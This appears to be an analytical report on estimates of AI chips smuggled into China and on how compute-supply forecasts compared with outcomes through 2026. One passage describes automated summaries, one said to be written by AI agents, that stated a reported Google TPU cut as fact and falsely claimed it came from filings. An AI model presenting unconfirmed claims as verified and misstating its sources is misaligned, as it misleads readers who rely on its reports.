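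Online advertisements suggest a larger number. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a CNAS study, found 57 Chinese listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per card listing. Applying those averages to every listing gives

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 ≈ 98,000 GPUs,

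which matches the study's figure of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Some listings may be fake, and several brokers may advertise the same servers. The total also describes stock on offer at one time, so even an accurate figure wouldn't equal a year's smuggling.

Resale prices show how scarce the chips are but can't by themselves show how many were smuggled. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than legal ones in the United States, which suggests that buyers could get them fairly easily. By October 2026, the asking price of an H200 server in China had roughly tripled in a year. Prices could have risen because smuggling fell or because demand grew faster than supply, so the increase doesn't show whether fewer chips were smuggled.

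Nvidia has disputed that smuggling is a large trade. It told the *Financial Times* that it had "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and called data centres built from smuggled products "a losing proposition". But Nvidia could have missed diversion, because it often can't follow a chip once a server maker or distributor has sold it. Grunewald and Fist argue that US law also gives exporters little incentive to look further. Chips are less useful without Nvidia's support, but Chinese buyers evidently still found them worth having, since they were paying more than the manufacturer's price.

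### Nvidia's sales to Singapore

Nvidia's Singapore revenue counts sales billed there, wherever the chips are shipped. Readers have often cited it as evidence of smuggling, mostly because they mistook the billing location for the destination. In its 10-K for fiscal 2025, Nvidia reported $23.7 billion of revenue from Singapore, 18 percent of its total and ten times the figure two years earlier. It says in a footnote that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoices and that shipments there were less than 2 percent of revenue. Two percent of Nvidia's $130.5 billion total revenue is $2.6 billion, so it billed at least nine times as much to Singapore as it shipped there.

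Grunewald and Fist made this mistake when they described the 18 percent as Nvidia's exports to Singapore. They argue that the region was unlikely to need so many chips, and infer that a reasonable share went to China. If all the chips had been H100s at $25,000 to $32,000 each, the $23.7 billion would have bought 740,000 to 950,000, but the shipments would have contained at most 104,000. The error weakens one of their arguments but doesn't affect their estimate of the number of smuggled chips, which doesn't use Nvidia's Singapore revenue.

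Singapore companies may still have been involved in smuggling, despite the low shipment figure. In early 2025 Singapore arrested three people over $390 million of servers that had gone to Malaysia. That is less than 2 percent of what Nvidia billed to Singapore, so the 18 percent figure could still be a poor measure of smuggling even if the case is real.

On Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) in August, Colette Kress said that Singapore's share of billed revenue had risen to 22 percent, and that over 99 percent of the data-centre compute revenue billed there was for US-based customers. This is Nvidia's own statement about a single quarter, and a US-based customer may install its chips in another country, but it still makes Singapore's billing total almost useless as evidence about China.

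In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, Nvidia then switched from reporting revenue by billing address to reporting it by the location of each customer's headquarters. The *Segment Information* note in its next 10-K restates the earlier years, and Singapore no longer has its own line. The table compares the fiscal 2025 figures under the two methods.

| Fiscal 2025 revenue | By billing address | By headquarters | Change |
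|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion | +$16.2 billion |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion | +$3.0 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion | +$7.9 billion |
| Singapore and all others | $31.6 billion | $4.4 billion | −$27.2 billion |

The extra $7.9 billion in the restated figure for China doesn't measure chips that entered the country, because a Chinese company can legally buy chips for a data centre abroad and a Chinese server maker can sell to customers anywhere. Nvidia warns that the end customer and the shipping location may differ from the location of the buyer's headquarters. It estimates that 76 percent of the data-centre revenue attributed to Taiwan in fiscal 2026 was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

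### From known cases to a total

Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Their main calculation is

chips per year = number of sellers × monthly sales per seller × 12.

The estimate assumes that there are 38 to 150 sellers and that each sells 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The range for sellers is based on press reports of about 70 and the researchers' own searches. The geometric means of the two ranges are 75 sellers and 130 chips, which give about 118,000 chips a year. The full model also includes a 20 percent chance that cloud companies were diverting much larger orders, which raises the estimate.

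The estimate depends less on the number of sellers than on how many chips each one sells. The press reports Grunewald and Fist collected suggest an average of about 200 chips a year per seller. At that rate, 75 sellers would account for only 15,000. Their model assumes nearly eight times as much for a typical seller, because reporters found single orders of 2,000 or more and may have missed the biggest operations. That assumption is reasonable, but it makes the estimate depend largely on sales that nobody observed. Their range also extends far below 100,000 chips, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least that many.

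Two later estimates extend to the end of 2025. The table gives central values, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | Uses Grunewald and Fist | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips in 2025 | Not covered | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents by end of 2025 | Not covered | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

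ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* projects its 2025 estimate from Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024. The top of its 2025 range is about three times the bottom, compared with 45 times for the 2024 estimate, so the projection probably carries over the central value without most of the uncertainty. Epoch AI counts about 30 percent more chips in 2025 but 54 percent more computing power, because it assumes that roughly half were Blackwells.

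Epoch AI makes two estimates of the same total. One counts chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which it calls diversion, and the other counts chips on sale in China. A smuggled chip normally passes through both stages, so adding the estimates would count it twice. Five of Epoch AI's cases appear in both its lists. Some Supermicro servers may also be counted twice, because the *Financial Times* named them among those on sale in the months when prosecutors say $510 million of them went to China.

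The diversion estimate starts from alleged cases worth about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts them for claims that may be false and for chips that may not have reached China, then divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks investigators and reporters have found. A rough version of the calculation is as follows:

1. Take three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, the midpoint of Epoch AI's range, or about 106,000 H100-equivalents.
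2. Add, for illustration, half of the 111,000 that Epoch AI attributes to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, or about 55,000.
3. Add 30,000 for all the other cases, for a total of 191,000.
4. Multiply by 80 percent, Epoch AI's central value for the accuracy of the reports, to get 153,000.
5. Divide by the detection rate.

| Assumed detection rate | Smuggled H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
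| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

Epoch AI's simulation gives a median of 530,000 smuggled chips and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, for which there is no direct evidence. Epoch AI chose a central value of about 25 percent for the rate, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its report gives the rate's upper limit as 80 percent in the main text and 60 percent in a note.

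The estimate from sales inside China uses Grunewald and Fist's method, with a higher limit on sales per seller during the H20 restrictions. Epoch AI then raises the result because it thinks about 18 percent of smuggled chips bypass the sellers that journalists can find. This gives 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The overlap with the diversion estimate is encouraging, but both ranges are so wide that overlap was likely. Epoch AI's agreement with the other two studies is weaker evidence, since all three use the same assumptions about sellers.

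Epoch AI combines its two estimates by averaging a draw from each, with more weight on diversion. If one draw is 200,000 and the other is 2 million, a simple average is 1.1 million, well above either median. Averaging raises the combined median to 660,000, as Epoch AI acknowledges. It also produces a lower limit of 290,000, higher than that of either estimate. That would make sense if the errors in the two estimates were independent, but both estimates depend heavily on what reporters and investigators found. If the simulation instead drew from only one estimate in each run, the lower limit would be between 180,000 and 230,000. That seems a more realistic minimum, though the central estimate would change little.

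### The December 2026 indictment

The two largest cases in Epoch AI's list, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up almost 90 percent of the computing power in it. Epoch AI counted them separately in April 2026 because Megaspeed and the unnamed company in the Supermicro indictment appeared to be different companies with different suppliers. On 8 December prosecutors announced a new version of that indictment, which connects the two cases. It adds a Chinese executive, Shuwei Shao, as a defendant and alleges that he used his companies to order servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026).

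Epoch AI may have counted some chips twice, depending on which imports its Megaspeed figure includes. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had found the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as possibly smuggled, though it allows that none may have gone to China. If the 136,000 include Supermicro servers from the indictment, some of the same chips are in both cases. But Bloomberg's count may leave those servers out if Shao's companies imported them under their own names, in which case it would be correct to add the figures from the two cases.

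If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were also in the Supermicro total, which is the most extreme case, the total for the alleged cases would fall from 282,000 H100-equivalents to 171,000. The rough diversion estimate at a 25 percent detection rate would fall from 610,000 to about 435,000. Epoch AI's combined figure would fall by less, because its estimate from sales inside China doesn't use the Megaspeed case. Serial numbers could show whether the same chips were counted twice, if prosecutors present them at trial.

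## How forecasts made from these sources have fared

Several forecasts about the legal supply chain can now be checked against outcomes, though the number of chips smuggled may never be known. The last column of each table below shows the forecast divided by the outcome, so a figure under 1 means the forecast was too low.

Some well-known forecasts can't be scored. Google publishes no count of its TPUs, so forecasts of its 2026 output can't be checked against an official figure. Nobody recounted TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2025, so the forecasts of 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month are also untested.

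### Outcomes that companies disclosed

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, recorded the spending plans that Alphabet and Amazon announced for 2025. The other company forecasts come from earnings reports.

| Forecast | Made | Outcome | Forecast ÷ outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley: TSMC makes 1.1 million Trainium2 chips in 2025 | February 2025 | About 1.1 million | 1.0 |
| Alphabet: capital spending of $75 billion in 2025 | Early 2025 | $91–93 billion | 0.81–0.82 |
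| Amazon: capital spending of $100 billion in 2025 | Early 2025 | $128 billion | 0.78 |
| Micron: revenue of $12.2–12.8 billion for September to November 2025 | September 2025 | $13.6 billion | 0.90–0.94 |
| Nvidia: revenue of $108.0 billion for the quarter to October 2026 | One quarter ahead | $115.8 billion | 0.93 |

Amazon has only partly disclosed the first outcome. Its figure of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips includes those it received in 2024, which analysts put at roughly 300,000. If the 2024 number was actually 200,000, the ratio of forecast to outcome falls to 0.92, and if it was 400,000, the ratio rises to 1.1. Morgan Stanley was also forecasting production at TSMC, which comes some weeks before a chip reaches Amazon. Its forecast was still much closer than Epoch AI's later figure of 2.5 million. According to Epoch AI, the bank worked from Amazon's share of TSMC's packaging wafers.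 The same forecast said TSMC would make about 180,000 Trainium3 chips in 2025, which nobody can check because Amazon has given no number.

In the other four rows, companies underestimated their own spending or revenue. Alphabet and Amazon each spent about a quarter more than they had planned. Micron and Nvidia missed by less, and partly on purpose, since managers would rather beat a revenue forecast than fall short of it. Without its sales to China, which the forecast left out, Nvidia's ratio would be 0.95.

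### Outcomes known only from later estimates

The outcomes in the second table are less certain. The 44 percent for TSMC is the company's own October forecast, and the 130,000 wafers is a September estimate for the end of the year. JPMorgan's forecast comes from Deep News' *JPMorgan Raises TPU Forecast Again on CoWoS Capacity Support* (2026).

| Forecast | Made | Later estimate | Forecast ÷ estimate |
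|---|---|---|---|
| SEMI Vision newsletter: CoWoS capacity of 90,000–110,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 | Late 2024 | 130,000 | 0.69–0.85 |
| JPMorgan: 115,000 wafers a month at the same date | January 2026 | 130,000 | 0.88 |
| Kuo: Nvidia orders 370,000 CoWoS wafers for 2025 | March 2025 | 377,000 | 0.98 |
| TSMC: 2026 revenue grows by close to 30% | January 2026 | 44% growth | 0.90 |
| Dean: 18 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025 | April 2025 | 20–22 million | 0.82–0.90 |
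| Patel and colleagues: Huawei makes 250,000–300,000 Ascends in 2026 | September 2025 | 1.5 million | 0.17–0.20 |

The Huawei forecast is by far the least accurate, although the outcome is also the least certain, because half of the 1.5 million comes from a report of what Huawei planned to make. The miss is smaller in computing power. Patel and colleagues forecast 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, equal to about 230,000 H100s, which is 26% of the 880,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's 2026 output.

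Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei's output would fall if it got no more foreign memory. They were wrong mainly because of the 950PR, Huawei's chip without HBM. Readers who took away only the headline that output would fall missed the condition about memory.

### The compute forecast in AI 2027

Dean's forecast is part of AI 2027, a scenario of AI development that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. Dean set out each step, so readers can find where the error came in.

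Dean expected packaging and HBM to limit chip production. TSMC had announced plans to expand packaging capacity 1.6 times a year, and SK Hynix projected the same growth in HBM demand. Dean thought both would beat those figures and double each year. He then divided by 1.2, because newer chips are harder to make, and multiplied by 1.35 for improvements in chip design:

2.0 ÷ 1.2 × 1.35 ≈ 2.25.

The computing power of each year's new chips would therefore slightly more than double each year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* puts the actual growth in 2025 at 2.7 times, exactly what Dean's figures give without the division by 1.2. The exact match must be partly luck. But the HBM market grew 1.9 times that year, from about $18 billion to $35 billion, and CoWoS capacity will have grown at about the same yearly rate since the end of 2024 if it reaches 130,000 wafers a month. Dean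 was right that suppliers would beat their plans, but the allowance for difficulty looks like the mistake.

The table's outcome of 20 to 22 million H100-equivalents comes from two rough calculations. Epoch AI had counted more than 15 million through the third quarter of 2025, according to *AI Compute Growth Simulator*, a web page built on its figures. At 3.3-fold annual growth, that count would reach about 20 million by December. Epoch AI also estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled, roughly 3 percent of the world's total, which implies a total of 22 million. Both calculations start from Epoch AI's chip counts, so one doesn't confirm the other.

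The ratio of 0.82 to 0.90 makes Dean's forecast look more accurate than it was. He assumed that the world had 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025, which implies a starting point of about 7 million. Dean's starting figure was too high and his growth rate was too low, so the two errors partly cancelled. They are unlikely to cancel again in 2026, for which he forecast 25 million H100-equivalents of new chips worldwide. Epoch AI expects 23 million from Nvidia alone.

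Dean's clearest mistake was calling it "very unlikely" that wafer production would limit AI chips within three years. CNAS lists wafers among the tightest constraints of 2026. His arithmetic was sound. He put AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre output at no more than 3 percent in 2023 and considered what would happen if it doubled every year, which gives 12 percent for 2025, the same as Epoch AI's later estimate. But he counted the two nodes together, and the shortage came at 3 nanometres, where Chiam and colleagues put AI's share for 2026 at just under 60 percent.

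AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) rates compute growth as "mostly on pace", except possibly for the largest training run. The group was grading its own forecasts, but its rating is fair for total compute at the end of 2025.

### How a TPU forecast became Google's target

The most repeated claim about Google's 2026 output is that it was cut from 4 million TPUs to 3 million. The 4 million began as an outside analysts' forecast. Peddie, in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling*, reports that forecasts for 2026 had jumped from about 2 million to about 4 million. On 5 December 2025, Nystedt (2025) passed on a media report that the forecasts of 4 million were wrong because TSMC's packaging capacity wouldn't grow substantially until 2027. Zuhair, in *Google’s TPUs May Deliver ‘Impressive’ Performance*, relayed a ChinaTimes story that analysts at Fubon Research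 expected fewer TPUs than their rivals did, also because of packaging.

On 3 January, Duprey (2026), in *Here’s Why Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Holds the Keys to AI’s Explosive Growth*, credited Korea Economic Daily with a report that Google itself had reduced its production target. Duprey first writes "reportedly", but a paragraph later states as fact that the shortage "forced Google to cut its production target".

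Two summaries that appear to be automated then left out the doubt. Silicon Wire's *Alphabet Loses TPU Production Slots as NVIDIA Locks Up CoWoS Capacity*, which AI agents wrote, states the cut as fact and says all its facts come from filings, official statements and verified data. Google does not disclose TPU volumes, so this figure could not have come from a filing. Rallies' *Google Slashes 2026 TPU Target 25% Due to Taiwan Semiconductor CoWoS Bottleneck* goes further, saying that "leading cloud providers" are lowering their targets by as much as 25 percent. This is probably the Google figure again, since a cut from 4 million to 3 million is 25 percent. Rallies also repeats Duprey's remark about TSMC doubling its revenue by 2028, so Duprey is the likely source.

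In May CNAS cited Duprey for the same numbers but wrote that analysts had revised their forecasts. That is probably more accurate, but it isn't what Duprey wrote. CNAS also cited The Information for the broader point that Google couldn't secure enough manufacturing capacity. The shortage is therefore better supported than the figure of 3 million, which appears in four publications but traces back to one newspaper report.

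Other forecasters were moving the opposite way. Four days after Duprey's article, JPMorgan raised its forecast for 2026 to 3.7 million. DIGITIMES expected 3.325 million.

The headline of Rallies' *Nvidia Cuts Rubin GPU Output Forecast to 1.5M Units* describes a decision by Nvidia, but the text reports projections from the bank KeyBanc. Tom's Hardware's *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028* and TechSpot both report Fubon's estimate that Nvidia would supply 8.2 million data-centre GPUs in 2026, and both figures come from the same client note. Epoch AI's figure is 5.9 million.

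Nvidia's revenue doesn't yet show whether Fubon's or Epoch AI's figure is closer. Its data-centre revenue for the six months to 25 October 2026 was $196.6 billion. If 80 to 89 percent of that was for compute, Nvidia sold 3.9 million to 4.4 million chips at $40,000 each, which favours Fubon, or 2.9 million to 3.2 million at $55,000 each, which favours Epoch AI. The difference between Fubon and Epoch AI may be mostly about the price per chip.

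### What averaging can gain

Averaging several forecasts removes the errors that differ between them and leaves the errors they share. Suppose each forecast has a typical error of 20 percent, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. At ρ = 0 the forecasters err independently, and at ρ = 1 they all make the same error. For the average of n forecasts,

typical error = 20% × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n).

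| Forecasts averaged | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 17.3% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 10.0% | 15.8% | 18.4% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 14.8% | 18.1% |
| No limit | 0% | 14.1% | 17.9% |

When forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, averaging ten of them is hardly better than using one. Adding a single independent forecast reduces the error more than adding any number of further correlated ones. If an analyst averages the four correlated forecasts and then gives that average equal weight with one independent forecast of the same quality, the error falls from 18.4 to 13.6 percent.

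Shared error makes forecasters seem more certain than they are. When their errors have a correlation of 0.8, forecasts with a 20 percent error typically differ from one another by only about 9 percent. Someone who saw four of them and assumed they were independent would estimate the error of their average at 4.5 percent, about a quarter of its true size.

The three TPU forecasts of 3.0, 3.325 and 3.7 million average 3.34 million. If the forecasts are independent, their spread implies an error of about 0.2 million in that average. If they have a correlation of 0.8, the implied error is about 0.7 million, enough to cover both the old forecast of 4 million and an outcome well below 3 million. The figure of 0.8 is only an illustration, but there is reason to expect some correlation because at least two of the three forecasts depend on estimates of how much packaging capacity TSMC had.

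### Whether the errors run in one direction

None of the 11 forecasts in the two tables was clearly too high. The errors tend to be larger for forecasts that look further ahead. Micron's and Nvidia's forecasts for one quarter ahead were 6 to 10 percent too low, Alphabet's and Amazon's forecasts for a year were about 20 percent too low, and the midpoint of the newsletter's packaging forecast for two years ahead was 23 percent too low.

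One reason is that outsiders start from suppliers' plans. TSMC had announced growth of 1.6 times a year, which would take its packaging capacity from 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 96,000 at the end of 2026. The midpoint of the newsletter's forecast was close to that figure, at 100,000, so the forecast may have restated TSMC's plan, which TSMC then beat.

A supplier can also add capacity that doesn't appear in any construction schedule. KGI's *CoWoS 產能預估有進一步上修的空間* (2026), a March note from the Taiwanese broker, raised its forecast of CoWoS capacity at the end of 2027 from 155,000 wafers a month to 170,000. The broker's supply-chain survey suggested that TSMC might use for CoWoS some of the floor space it had planned for another packaging process.

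Forecasters seem to have underestimated the industry's total output while often expecting new products and new buildings too early. In the same note, KGI cut its forecast of Rubin's share of Nvidia's shipments because HBM4 was in short supply. The Rubin forecast that Rallies misreported fell from 2 million to 1.5 million, also because of HBM4. TSMC's second Arizona fab is opening about a year later than first promised.

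All 11 forecasts come from one boom, so they are closer to a single observation than to 11 independent ones, and adding 20 percent to every future forecast would be a mistake. A table of forecasts from the glut that followed the pandemic would probably show ratios above 1.

In a survey of forecasts for 2025 that the AI Futures Project describes, respondents underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half but overestimated progress on a coding benchmark. They expected a top score of 88 percent, and the best was 81 percent.

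### Totals, companies and quarters

Estimates of a total have an advantage over estimates of its parts when a known figure constrains the total. Epoch AI's estimate of the number of Nvidia chips was 8 percent above Jensen Huang's figure for Hopper and 15 percent below his figure for Blackwell, but only 2 percent below for the two combined. Nvidia's revenue is known, so assigning too much of it to Hopper leaves too little for Blackwell, and the two errors partly cancel in the total.

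Other errors cancel only by chance. In H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's early figures were about 0.3 million too high for Hopper, 0.7 million too high for Trainium2 and 1.15 million too low for Blackwell, counting each Blackwell as 2.5 H100s. Ignoring direction, these errors total more than 2 million, but they change the overall count by only about 0.1 million. Nothing connects Amazon's chips to Nvidia's revenue, so the next set of errors could just as easily all be in the same direction.

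The two most accurate forecasts in the tables nevertheless concern single companies. Morgan Stanley and Kuo were using information about packaging that Amazon and Nvidia had already arranged with TSMC for the year in progress, while Dean was extrapolating growth for the whole world. Knowledge of existing orders seems to have mattered more than whether the forecast was for a company or a total. Two successes are weak evidence, though, and analysts are more likely to remember a forecast that came true.

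Quarterly figures are harder for outsiders to forecast than annual totals. Epoch AI estimates that the HBM market nearly doubled in 2025 but shrank from $7.5 billion to $6.5 billion in the first quarter. A forecaster who knew the annual total in advance and divided it by four would have predicted $8.8 billion for that quarter, 35 percent too high.

### Totals for the end of 2027

Dean forecasts 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Reaching that from 20 to 22 million at the end of 2025 requires growth of 2.1 to 2.2 times a year. Metaculus' *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028* (2025), a question on a public forecasting site, has an estimate of 64.8 million, from only three forecasters. If Nvidia adds 23 million in 2026, the world will have at least 43 million by the end of that year, before counting other companies' new chips or subtracting retired ones.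 Growth of only 1.5 times in 2027 would then reach 64.8 million, so the Metaculus estimate looks low.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts current growth at about 2.2 times a year, almost exactly the rate Dean's figure requires. It projects that a shortage of EUV lithography machines will slow growth to 1.25 times a year by 2031. But its projections draw heavily on the AI Futures Project's forecast, so it gives Dean's figure little independent support.
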